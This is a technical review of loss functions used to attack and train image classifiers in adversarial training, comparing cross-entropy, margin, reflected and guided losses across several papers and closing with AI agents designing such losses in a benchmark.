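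Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, work out the range of cross-entropy losses that both correctly classified and misclassified inputs can have. A misclassified input always has a loss of at least log 2, and a correctly classified one can have a loss arbitrarily close to log K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, an input with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could therefore be classified correctly or incorrectly. With 1,000 classes, the range extends to 6.91. With two classes there is no such range, because both limits are log 2.

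The table does not show whether a real model would produce both outputs near the same input. Robey and colleagues also give a complete example, a linear classifier with a two-dimensional input (x₁, x₂) and the three logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The original input (0, −1) has logits (1, 0, 0), and its true class is the first. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

Increasing x₁ raises the third logit and lowers the second, and decreasing it does the reverse. A cross-entropy attack pushes towards both wrong classes at once, so these pushes cancel along this axis. The highest cross-entropy in the region, 0.97, is at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. A margin attack on the third class moves diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The prediction there is wrong, even though the cross-entropy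 is lower, at 0.92.

This example depends on the shape of the region. Under the ℓ∞ norm with the same radius, the attacker can change both coordinates by the full 0.8, and the cross-entropy is highest at a corner that the model misclassifies.

### How far the two objectives can diverge

A short calculation limits the damage. Let M be the margin, the largest difference z_j − z_y over the wrong classes j. Then

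M ≤ log Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j − z_y) ≤ M + log(K − 1)

Cross-entropy increases with log((1 − p_y)/p_y), where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With K classes, this quantity is at least the margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1). The input with the highest cross-entropy therefore has a margin at most log(K − 1) below the largest in the permitted region. For ten classes, this bound is about 2.2. If some permitted perturbation produces a margin above 2.2, an exact cross-entropy attack also finds an error, but it can miss errors when the largest margin is smaller.

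Narrow errors may be common in robust networks because their confidence is low and their logits lie close together. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 widens the margins but leaves the limit of log(K − 1) unchanged, which is another reason why rescaling the logits affects the strength of a cross-entropy attack. With 1,000 classes the limit rises to 6.9, so loss and misclassification can disagree over a wider range of margins on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

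### BETA: a separate attack on each wrong class

Robey and colleagues call their margin attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and training with it BETA-AT. For each training image, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It creates one perturbation δ_j for every wrong class j.
2. For a fixed number of steps, it changes each δ_j to increase z_j − z_y and projects the result back into the permitted region.
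3. It compares the final margins and keeps the perturbation with the largest one.
4. It computes the cross-entropy at that perturbed image and updates the model's parameters to reduce it.

The first three steps closely resemble the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues, who used it to test models and not to train them.

Robey and colleagues prove that the margin problem is equivalent to the original problem with the 0-1 error. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error; if that margin is negative, no permitted perturbation does. The proof covers any classifier, whereas the corresponding theorem for MultiTargeted covers only linear ones.

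The more general result relies on the assumption that the attacker has found the exact maximum. In a neural network, each of the K − 1 searches can stop at a local maximum. Any positive margin found still proves that the model errs, but a negative margin after ten gradient steps doesn't prove that the model is safe.

The paper also contains a smoothed version, which trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives more weight to those with larger margins. Robey and colleagues derive it by replacing the largest margin with (1/μ) log Σ_{j≠y} e^(μ(z_j − z_y)). This expression is an upper bound on that margin, since a sum of exponentials is never smaller than its largest term, but they describe it as a lower bound. With μ = 1 and one perturbation shared by all classes, maximising the expression would be the same as maximising cross-entropy. The error does not affect the perturbations,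 because the algorithm still searches for each class's perturbation separately.

BETA works well for testing existing models. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA with RMSprop, a standard optimiser, gave robust accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and BETA was about five times faster on average. However, 30 steps of automatic PGD on the targeted DLR loss did as well or slightly better on all nine networks. These results support attacking each wrong class separately, but they do not show that the plain margin is the best loss for doing so.

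### What BETA-AT does to the trained model

For the training experiments, Robey and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They report results for each model's best checkpoint, chosen on held-out validation data, and its last checkpoint. The number after each method's name gives the attack steps, and APGD stands for automatic PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | APGD, best / last | BETA-10, best / last | PGD-40, best / last |
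|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% | 44.36% / 42.62% | 43.64% / 40.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64% | 43.34% / 41.33% | 44.31% / 40.97% | 47.76% / 42.92% |
| MART-10 | 78.80% | 45.00% / 42.90% | 44.81% / 41.22% | 48.41% / 41.55% |
| BETA-AT-5 | 87.02% | 41.44% / 41.02% | 42.62% / 42.61% | 43.94% / 42.56% |
| BETA-AT-10 | 85.37% | 44.32% / 44.12% | 44.54% / 44.36% | 45.22% / 45.00% |
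| BETA-AT-20 | 82.11% | 45.27% / 45.25% | 46.91% / 45.90% | 49.20% / 48.70% |

Under APGD, ten-step BETA-AT and ten-step PGD training are practically tied at the best checkpoint, at 44.32% and 44.36%. At the last checkpoint, BETA-AT leads by 1.5 points, 44.12% to 42.62%.

The APGD column probably understates the difference. The last PGD-trained model has 42.62% accuracy under APGD but only 39.45% under 40-step PGD, although APGD is meant to be the stronger attack. The most informative figure for each checkpoint is its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. From the best checkpoint to the last, this falls from 43.64% to 39.45% with PGD training, but only from 44.32% to 44.12% with BETA-AT-10. BETA-AT-10 also has higher accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these models, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs,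 so the small differences at the best checkpoints are weak evidence.

The attack takes ten steps against each of nine wrong classes, which requires 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. Including the parameter update, the totals are 91 and 11, so BETA-AT-10 requires about eight times as much computation. BETA-AT-20, the most robust model in the table, requires 181 gradients. A ten-step attack would require 990 gradients on CIFAR-100 and 9,990 on ImageNet.

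Even the version with the fewest steps, BETA-AT-5, uses 45 gradients for the attack, and it was less robust at its best checkpoint than the PGD-10 model. Robey and colleagues compared training times for PGD, TRADES and BETA-AT with 5, 10 and 20 steps each, so no PGD run used nearly as many gradients as BETA-AT-10. It remains unknown whether PGD with 90 steps, or with nine restarts of ten steps, would have done as well as BETA-AT-10.

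### Does the mismatch cause robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to using the wrong attack loss. Their evidence is the small gap between BETA-AT's best and last checkpoints. When they tracked accuracy under 20-step PGD during training, the PGD-trained model's test accuracy fell after the first learning rate cut, but the BETA-AT model's did not.

The theory shows that training on cross-entropy attacks comes with no guarantee of robustness, but it does not predict robust overfitting, in which robustness declines late in training. Robust overfitting also involves a growing gap between robustness on training images and on test images, and a mismatched attack loss affects both sets. The mismatch could explain why an attack misses errors, but not why the model keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on new ones.

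The experiment changes several things at once. BETA-AT replaces the attack loss, searches in nine directions and uses nine times as many attack gradients. Its perturbations also no longer maximise the training loss, so they will tend to have a lower cross-entropy than those from an equally thorough cross-entropy attack, which changes the size of the parameter updates. Any of these changes could reduce overfitting. Training runs that change only the attack loss, such as those of Gowal and colleagues, separate the causes better.

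Two-class problems would allow a cleaner test. With two classes, cross-entropy is higher on every misclassified input than on any correctly classified one, so the mismatch is absent. If the mismatch were the whole cause, adversarial training on two classes would not overfit in this way. Robey and colleagues ran all their experiments on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so their claim is still a hypothesis that fits one set of runs.

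### With two classes, the exact attacks coincide

Cross-entropy, −p_y and log(1 − p_y) have the same exact maximisers for any number of classes. With two classes, the margin M = z_w − z_y, where w is the wrong class, also has these maximisers, because p_y = 1/(1 + e^M) falls whenever M rises. If attacks using two of these losses give different results on a two-class model, the difference must come from the optimisation.

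The upper-bound argument is too general as it stands, because it also applies to the two-class case. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error with two classes, yet maximising it exactly still finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. An attack loss must rank every misclassified output above every correct one. The margin does this for any number of classes, while cross-entropy does it only for two.

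### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, independently proposed giving the attacker a lower bound on the 0-1 error. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with a single output f(x) whose sign is the prediction. With z = y·f(x), which is positive for a correct prediction, the two losses are

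training loss: log(1 + e^(−z))

attack loss: −log(1 + e^z)

They call the attack loss the reflected loss because its graph is the training loss reflected through the origin. It is also the log-probability of the wrong class, since z = −M. It therefore has the same exact maximisers as cross-entropy, but a different gradient. At z = 5, where the model is confident and correct, the reflected loss has a slope of 0.993, while cross-entropy has a slope of 0.0067, about 150 times smaller.

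The reflected loss is also concave in z, which allows Mianjy and Arora to prove a convergence guarantee for PGD. They study a network with one hidden layer and leaky ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and shrink negative ones. Only the hidden layer learns. They assume that the step size α is small enough and that some permitted perturbation makes the network err by a sufficient margin. Let q* be the wrong-class probability at such a perturbation and q the one that PGD reaches after T steps with radius ε. Then

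q* ≤ 2q + 4ε²/(αT)

With enough steps, PGD reaches at least about half the wrong-class probability of the best attack. This bound is useful in a proof about average loss, but it doesn't guarantee that PGD will cause an error on every vulnerable input. If the best attack raises the wrong-class probability to 0.9, PGD may reach only 0.45, and the model would still classify that input correctly.

A second theorem covers training as a whole. It assumes bounded inputs and two classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin γ larger than the attack radius ε. Under these assumptions, adversarial training reaches a given small robust error after a number of updates proportional to 1/(γ − ε)². The result holds for hidden layers of any width. However, except for linear networks, the guarantee covers only errors that exceed a chosen margin, and Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data of this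 kind do not require a neural network.

Their experiments on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST show how much the optimisation can matter. The table gives the error of an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units under each attack, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one sign step) | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| BIM (repeated sign steps) | 28.6% | 28.6% |
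| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 radius 2 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

The first two attacks use only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both losses, so the results are identical. The ℓ2 attack also depends on the gradient's length. Cross-entropy gradients are so short on a confident model that the attack hardly moves the input, and the model appears almost perfectly robust. The ℓ∞ version of PGD fails in a similar way, presumably because Mianjy and Arora used raw gradient steps there too.

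After adversarial training, the differences shrink. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks with cross-entropy had an error of 3.4% under the reflected ℓ2 attack, compared with 0.8% for a model trained on the reflected attacks. Training on the weaker cross-entropy attack had already removed most of the errors. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training does not need a strong attack to succeed.

### Several wrong classes and a greedy choice

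With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose which wrong class to make more probable. Mianjy and Arora take the one that is currently the most probable and show that this can fail even for a linear model. In their example, an input (x₁, x₂) has the three logits (2x₁, x₁, 10x₂). At the point (1, 0) these are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The second class has the next-highest logit, but no perturbation within a radius of 0.3 can raise it above the first. The third logit can exceed the first, since at (1, 0.3) it is 3 and the first is still 2.

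A gradient attack on the ordinary margin, started at the original point, would lower x₁ and never find the error. Cross-entropy gives some weight to the third class, so its gradient at that point is about (−0.43, 0.90), and a full step in this direction causes an error. The margin is the correct objective, but a local search on it can do worse than the same search on cross-entropy. A separate search for each wrong class, as in BETA, also finds the error.

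Mianjy and Arora nevertheless used the greedy version to train a residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared it with ordinary PGD training at four radii from 2/255 to 16/255, using 2, 4, 16 or 32 attack steps. They tested every model at 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy differed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points between the two attack losses in all 16 comparisons. Training with 16 steps at 8/255 gave 48.92% for cross-entropy and 48.79% for the reflected loss.

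The greedy attack is no longer a lower bound on the error and has the flaw just described, so this is not a fair test of BETA's objective. The models also trained for only 20 epochs, too few to judge robust overfitting well. But the result shows that changing the attack loss can have almost no effect on what a network learns, even if the same change has a large effect when testing an ordinary network.

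### When minimising the worst-case loss minimises the error

Even with a perfect attacker, the defender minimises a substitute for the error, and a separate body of theory covers when minimising it also minimises the error. A loss is consistent if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. In ordinary two-class learning, a convex loss is consistent if it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) does.

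This guarantee fails under attack. According to Robey and colleagues, Bao and colleagues argued in 2020 that no convex loss has a closely related property, calibration, for linear models under attack. Awasthi and colleagues disputed the claim in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for all data distributions when an attacker can perturb the inputs.

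Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, give a small example. The inputs are +1 and −1, the labels are random, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. A model that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. A model that outputs 0.01 at +1 and −0.01 at −1 is wrong every time, because the attacker can always produce the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693, which a model reaches by outputting 0 everywhere. Shrinking the outputs further toward 0 brings the loss as close to the minimum as one likes, while the error remains twice the best possible.

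A convex loss rewards a model for staying near zero when the labels are uncertain, and near zero the attacker can flip the sign at almost no cost in loss. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this is the only obstacle. Under mild assumptions, a loss φ is consistent under attack exactly when some output v satisfies

(φ(v) + φ(−v))/2 < φ(0)

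or, in other words, when committing to a class can be cheaper than outputting zero. For a convex loss, the average on the left is never below φ(0). A loss that passes is min(1, max(1 − z/ρ, 0)), which falls from 1 to 0 as z goes from 0 to ρ and is flat elsewhere. At v = ρ, the average is 1/2, compared with φ(0) = 1.

Li and Telgarsky reply that convex losses are good enough if one chooses the decision threshold after training. In their example, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.02 makes the model predict −1 everywhere, which is optimal. For the logistic loss, they prove that with the best threshold, the robust error exceeds its optimum by at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 would therefore allow an excess error of about 12 percentage points. They also prove that adversarial training can bring the worst-case loss arbitrarily close to its optimum.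 This proof covers only networks with one hidden layer that stay close to their initial parameters, and it assumes an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation.

The counterexample is also unusual, as Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains. It depends on both labels being equally likely at inputs that the attacker can interchange. If the data have a continuous density, a convex loss such as the logistic is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank then bounds how quickly the error falls with the loss:

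- If some classifier has zero robust error, as when the two classes are more than 2ε apart, the robust error is at most the worst-case loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, a loss of 0.1 gives an error of at most 14%.
- If the labels remain clearly more likely to be one class than the other after the best possible attack, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. When the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, the constant for the logistic loss is about 20.
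- For two overlapping normal distributions, the bound weakens as the radius approaches half the distance between their means, and fails when it gets there.

These results are for two-class problems, where cross-entropy and margin attacks coincide, so they concern only the defender's loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends the approach to several classes and to restricted families of models, with smooth losses designed for the adversarial setting.

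Consistency describes what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, so it does not justify ranking two trained models by their loss. For example, a model that gives the ten-class output A on every attacked image has perfect robust accuracy and a loss of 2.21, while one that always gives output B has zero robust accuracy and a loss of 0.71. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for cross-entropy, the margin and DLR at every positive radius. Only a rescaled 0-1 error, plus a constant that may depend on the label, always ranks models correctly.

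The average margin can rank two models' robustness wrongly because margins vary in size between examples. Suppose that one model withstands every attack with a worst-case margin of −0.01. Another fails on 99% of examples with a margin of 0.001 but withstands attack on the rest with a margin of −10. The second model has the lower average, about −0.10, although it is almost never robust. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher classification error. The margin is a sound objective for attacking one example, but comparing the robustness of two models requires counting their errors under attack.

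## What changing only the attack loss does to the trained model

To learn whether a better attack loss also trains a better model, researchers have to change that loss while keeping the network, data, training loss and final test fixed. Gowal and colleagues made this comparison in 2020. The margin loss was an obvious candidate because Uesato and colleagues had used it in 2018 to make attacks converge faster.

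### Three attack losses and two training losses

In this experiment, the attack maximised cross-entropy, the margin, or the KL divergence that TRADES uses. The parameter update then minimised either the cross-entropy on the perturbed image or the TRADES loss. Two of the six combinations are standard adversarial training and TRADES. The other four use different losses for the attack and the update.

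Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. For each combination they trained two models, stopped each early based on its accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images, and kept the better of the two. Their weaker test of the resulting models was 40-step PGD on the margin loss. The stronger test combined automatic PGD on cross-entropy, automatic PGD on the DLR loss and the MultiTargeted attack, all with several restarts.

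| Training loss | Attack loss | Unaltered images | 40-step margin PGD | Stronger test | Drop between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Standard | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
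| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

Cross-entropy is the best attack loss for training in both halves of the table, although it usually produces a weaker attack than the margin loss against a robust network that is already trained.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. When Gowal and colleagues repeated standard training with cross-entropy ten times, accuracy in the stronger test varied by ±0.23 points. In standard training, cross-entropy leads KL by 2.27 points and the margin by 2.01, about nine or ten times that spread. The first row is the average of the ten runs and each of the others is the better of two runs, so the comparison slightly favours the other losses.

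The TRADES results are closer together. Cross-entropy leads KL by 0.85 points, and KL leads the margin loss by 0.63. These gaps are about four and three times the spread, but the spread comes from standard training and may be different for TRADES. Another experiment in the same paper suggests caution with gaps below one point, because five strengths of label smoothing gave results between 50.26% and 51.25% with no clear trend.

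### The same comparison with more data

Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection. These images had no human labels, so an ordinary classifier assigned their classes.

| Training loss | Attack loss | Unaltered images | 40-step margin PGD | Stronger test | Drop between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
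| Standard | KL | 91.86% | 59.49% | 56.89% | 2.60 |
| Standard | Margin | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 89.12% | 61.25% | 58.98% | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL | 88.36% | 61.11% | 59.45% | 1.66 |
| TRADES | Margin | 86.88% | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 |

In standard training, cross-entropy is still clearly the best, and its lead over the margin loss grows to 3.23 points. With TRADES, KL overtakes cross-entropy, but only by 0.47 points, about twice the ±0.25 spread in this setting. It is therefore unclear from the two tables whether KL or cross-entropy is the better attack loss for TRADES. The margin loss is the worst of the three for TRADES in both tables.

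The grid also helps explain why TRADES beats standard adversarial training. Without extra data, TRADES reaches 51.91% robust accuracy and standard adversarial training reaches 50.80%, but the two methods differ in both the attack loss and the training loss. Keeping the cross-entropy attack and changing only the training loss raises robust accuracy by 1.96 points, from 50.80% to 52.76%. Changing the attack to KL as well then lowers it by 0.85 points. Without extra data, the advantage of TRADES therefore comes from its training loss. With extra data, changing the training loss adds 0.57 points, and then changing the attack adds another 0.47.

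### The KL attack in standard training

Standard adversarial training with KL attacks produces a less robust model than the same training with cross-entropy attacks, but one that is 3.36 points more accurate on unaltered images. The robustness gap appears in both tests, so gradient masking is not needed to explain it. The simplest explanation is that the KL attack is too weak for this training and leaves the model closer to one trained without attacks.

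This may be because the KL attack does not use the label, so it moves the output away from the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose the model gives a cat image a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Moving the output away from this prediction may raise the cat probability, which would make the perturbed image easier to learn from than the original.

TRADES avoids this problem because its training loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. An image on which the outputs differ greatly is therefore useful for training even if the model classifies it correctly.

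### Why the margin models looked robust

Under 40-step margin PGD, the model trained in the standard way on margin attacks has the highest accuracy in both tables. In the stronger test, it loses 5.93 points without extra data and falls to fifth of six. With extra data, it loses 6.35 points and falls to last. Models trained in the standard way on cross-entropy attacks lose about three points between the same two tests.

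On the stronger test, the margin loss lowers the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by 2.01 points. A researcher who used only the weaker test would have concluded that it raises robust accuracy by 0.85 points. Accuracy on unaltered images barely improves, and with extra data it falls.

Gowal and colleagues interpret the large drop as gradient masking, which is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Their stronger test uses only gradient-based attacks and does not include a random search such as Square Attack. If gradient masking weakens every attack in the test, the margin models are even less robust than the results show. The paper also gives only one combined figure for the stronger test, so it is unclear whether the extra errors came from the additional steps and restarts, the other losses or the separate search for each class.

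### Possible reasons for the worse result

The experiment shows that margin attacks produce a less robust model under these training settings. It does not show why.

One possible explanation is that the model adapts to the search. Training lowers the loss on the images the attack returns, which it can do by removing errors or by changing the loss surface so that ten steps of the same search no longer reach the errors. The search may be easier to misdirect when it follows the margin gradient, which depends on only two logits at a time, than when it follows the cross-entropy gradient, which depends on all ten logits.

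The smaller drops with TRADES fit this explanation. With TRADES, the margin model's drop is 3.19 points instead of 5.93. TRADES trains the model to give similar outputs on nearby images, which should smooth the loss surface that the attack climbs. But Gowal and colleagues did not measure its shape in these models, so this remains a conjecture.

A mismatch between the attack loss and the training loss is not enough on its own to explain the result. TRADES with a cross-entropy attack is also mismatched, yet it is the most robust model in the grid without extra data.

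The choice of checkpoint may also contribute. If 40-step PGD overestimates the margin models' robustness on test images, it may do the same on validation images and lead to the selection of a checkpoint with strong masking. Gowal and colleagues warn, in connection with MART, that early stopping needs a strong attack. Choosing the checkpoints again with the stronger test would show how much of the two-point drop comes from the selection.

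### Other training runs with margin attacks

Robey and colleagues' BETA-AT, which attacks each wrong class separately, did not show the same loss of robustness. But it used nine times as many attack gradients as the grid's margin attack, trained a smaller network, and was evaluated with weaker tests than the stronger test in the grid.

A separate search for each class might prevent masking, because masking would have to make nine searches fail at once. Alternatively, BETA-AT's robust accuracy might drop under a stronger test. Adding a row for BETA-AT to the grid, with the same number of attack gradients for every loss, would distinguish between these possibilities.

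Mianjy and Arora's CIFAR-10 experiment is closer in design to the grid, because their attack also follows one wrong class at a time. Their loss nearly tied with cross-entropy in a test with 50-step PGD, but a similar test in the grid gave the wrong sign for the effect of the margin loss. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the two losses train equally robust models.

### The guided attack

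Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, start from the premise that a defence depends on the strength of the attack used to train it. Their attack, called GAMA, maximises the margin between probabilities plus a second term:

max_{j≠y} p_j(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

The second term is the squared Euclidean distance between the model's predicted probabilities on the perturbed and original images. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which only the margin remains.

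The gradient of the distance term is

2λ Σ_j ( p_j(x + δ) − p_j(x) ) ∇p_j(x + δ)

A class gets more weight the further its probability has already moved. This acts somewhat like momentum, since a search that has begun to raise the probability of "dog" tends to keep raising it. As with the TRADES attack, the gradient of this term is zero at the original image, so GAMA starts from random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full radius.

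Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the temporary term with the function 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)². Gradient ascent from x = −2 stops at a low peak at x = −1, where the function equals 1. The highest peak is at about x = 1.37, where it equals 5.85. Adding (x + 2)², the squared distance from the starting point, removes the low peak, so gradient ascent reaches about x = 1.70. As the weight of the added term falls to zero, the peak moves back to 1.37 and gradient ascent moves with it.

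Each part of the attack made it slightly stronger against a trained TRADES network. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the margin between logits and 53.94% with the margin between probabilities. Adding the squared distance lowered accuracy to 53.73%, and the full attack with the larger starting noise lowered it to 53.29%.

The weight on the distance term has to reach zero before the search ends. One of the paper's own models kept 48.40% accuracy under the attack without the term, and 47.76% when the term's weight fell to zero within 25 steps. The model kept 51.74% when the weight stayed fixed at the value used late in training, because the term continued to reward large changes in the output that did not cause errors.

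### Guided Adversarial Training

For training, Sriramanan and colleagues use a one-step version of the attack. The method, Guided Adversarial Training or GAT, processes each CIFAR-10 image as follows:

1. It moves every pixel value up or down at random by half the radius.
2. It computes the gradient of −log p_y(x + δ) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖² and takes one sign step as long as the full radius.
3. It projects the result back into the permitted region.
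4. It updates the parameters to lower the cross-entropy on the original image plus λ times the squared distance between the two outputs.

The attack leaves out the distance term in every other iteration to make the examples more varied. It uses cross-entropy instead of GAMA's margin because Sriramanan and colleagues wanted closely related losses for attack and training, and the margin is a poor training loss. Using the GAMA loss for both produced a model with only 23.22% accuracy on unaltered images and 10.98% under AutoAttack.

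The GAT paper compares GAT with FBF, a fast one-step method by Wong and colleagues. It also introduces TR-GAT, a ten-step method that replaces the usual TRADES attack with a guided attack in every other iteration.

| Method | Attack steps | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBF | 1 | ResNet-18 | 82.83% | 43.12% |
| GAT | 1 | ResNet-18 | 80.49% | 47.30% |
| FBF | 1 | WideResNet-34 | 82.05% | 43.14% |
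| GAT | 1 | WideResNet-34 | 85.17% | 50.27% |
| TRADES | 10 | ResNet-18 | 81.73% | 48.75% |
| TR-GAT | 10 | ResNet-18 | 81.32% | 49.62% |
| TRADES | 10 | WideResNet-34 | 84.92% | 53.18% |
| TR-GAT | 10 | WideResNet-34 | 83.58% | 53.32% |

With one attack step, GAT is 4.18 points more robust than FBF on the smaller network and 7.13 points more robust on the larger one, where FBF undergoes the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training. With ten steps, the guided attack adds only 0.87 and 0.14 points to TRADES's robustness and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

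On other datasets, GAT also beat the best competing one-step method under AutoAttack, by 4.41 points on MNIST but only 1.24 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On that subset, GAT reached 28.92% accuracy, while multi-step PGD training reached 32.98%.

### How much of the gain comes from the attack

GAT and FBF have different training losses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the attack. Sriramanan and colleagues also changed the attack and the training loss separately on the ResNet-18. In this table, the standard training loss is cross-entropy, and the "guided" loss adds the squared distance to it.

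| Attack loss | Training loss | Unaltered images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Standard | 89.24% | 34.23% | 33.16% |
| Guided | Standard | 90.21% | 33.57% | 32.29% |
| Cross-entropy | GAT | 80.05% | 51.80% | 44.21% |
| Guided, every iteration | GAT | 80.22% | 51.50% | 46.52% |
| Guided, alternating | GAT | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the training loss, which raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.05 points even with the ordinary cross-entropy attack. The guided attack then adds 3.09 points. With the standard training loss, accuracy is 0.87 points lower when the guided attack is used in training. The comparison between the first two rows is not perfectly controlled, since the standard one-step method also takes a shorter step.

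The 3.09-point gain under AutoAttack may be partly luck. When Sriramanan and colleagues trained GAT six more times, accuracy under 100-step PGD ranged from 51.70% to 52.35% and averaged 51.99%. The GAT model in the table scored 53.08%, higher than all six, and the model trained on cross-entropy attacks scored 51.80%. Under PGD, then, an average GAT run is hardly better than the cross-entropy model. The gap under AutoAttack is wider, but it comes from one model of each kind. If AutoAttack accuracy varies between runs in the same way, the average gain would be closer to two points than three.

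### Why one-step training benefits more

Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the first gradient. A one-step attack computes only one gradient, and the sign of each entry determines the entire change to that pixel value. If the gradient points towards a class that the attack cannot reach, the example is wasted. A ten-step attack recomputes the gradient after every step and can correct a bad start, so it benefits less from a better initial direction. They add that attack strength limits one-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training.

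Their tests on the trained TRADES network support the first part of this explanation. With ten steps of PGD, adding the squared distance to the probability margin did not strengthen the attack. The network's accuracy was 54.87% without the added term and 54.96% with it. Accuracy under the guided attack fell to 54.27% only when they replaced PGD with the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves the perturbation part of the way towards a corner of the permitted region at each step. TR-GAT also uses Frank–Wolfe, so its small gain may come from the search method rather than the loss.

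Gowal and colleagues' results support the second part. In standard training with an unchanged cross-entropy attack, their extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.61 points. Across their grid, changing only the attack loss, with the training loss and data held fixed, shifted robust accuracy by at most 3.23 points.

But the first gradient does not explain why the guided attack did not help when one-step training used the standard training loss. The match between the attack loss and the training loss may matter. GAT's training loss penalises the distance between the two outputs, and the guided attack searches for images where that distance is large. The standard training loss does not penalise this distance. The TRADES results without extra data show that matching the losses is not always best, but it may matter more for a one-step attack, which has no further steps in which to find a large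 distance by other means.

### Feature scattering

In 2019, Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang extended the idea of an attack without labels in a method called feature scattering. It perturbs a whole batch of images together, rather than each image separately, so that the set of outputs moves as far as possible from the outputs on the original images. It measures this by the optimal-transport distance, which is the least total movement that turns one set of outputs into the other. The method then trains the model on the perturbed images with their labels.

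The resulting model at first looked very robust, but Gowal and colleagues list feature scattering among the defences that stronger attacks later broke. Their own result with margin attacks was similar. In both cases, a new attack loss produced a model that did well in weaker tests and much worse in stronger ones. Attacks based on the distance between outputs do not always lead to this failure, since TRADES and GAT both use one and kept most of their robustness under AutoAttack.

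### Attack losses written by AI agents

AI agents have also begun to design attack losses. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models 140 research tasks, each to improve one component of a machine-learning system. In one task, the agent rewrites both the attack and the training loss of an adversarial training program, while the network, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and final attacks stay fixed. The agent sees working code for standard training, PGD training, TRADES, MART and a version of TRADES that also perturbs the model's parameters. Its method must work on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main experiment, each of five models had at most 20 actions and three test runs, and no web access.

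OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote an attack that maximises the sum of cross-entropy and a smoothed margin:

−log p_y + log(1 + e^(z_m − z_y))

Here m is the wrong class with the highest logit. The second term is the cross-entropy the model would have if y and m were the only classes. Its gradient is ∇(z_m − z_y) multiplied by p_m/(p_m + p_y), so the new loss keeps cross-entropy's push towards every wrong class and adds a push towards m.

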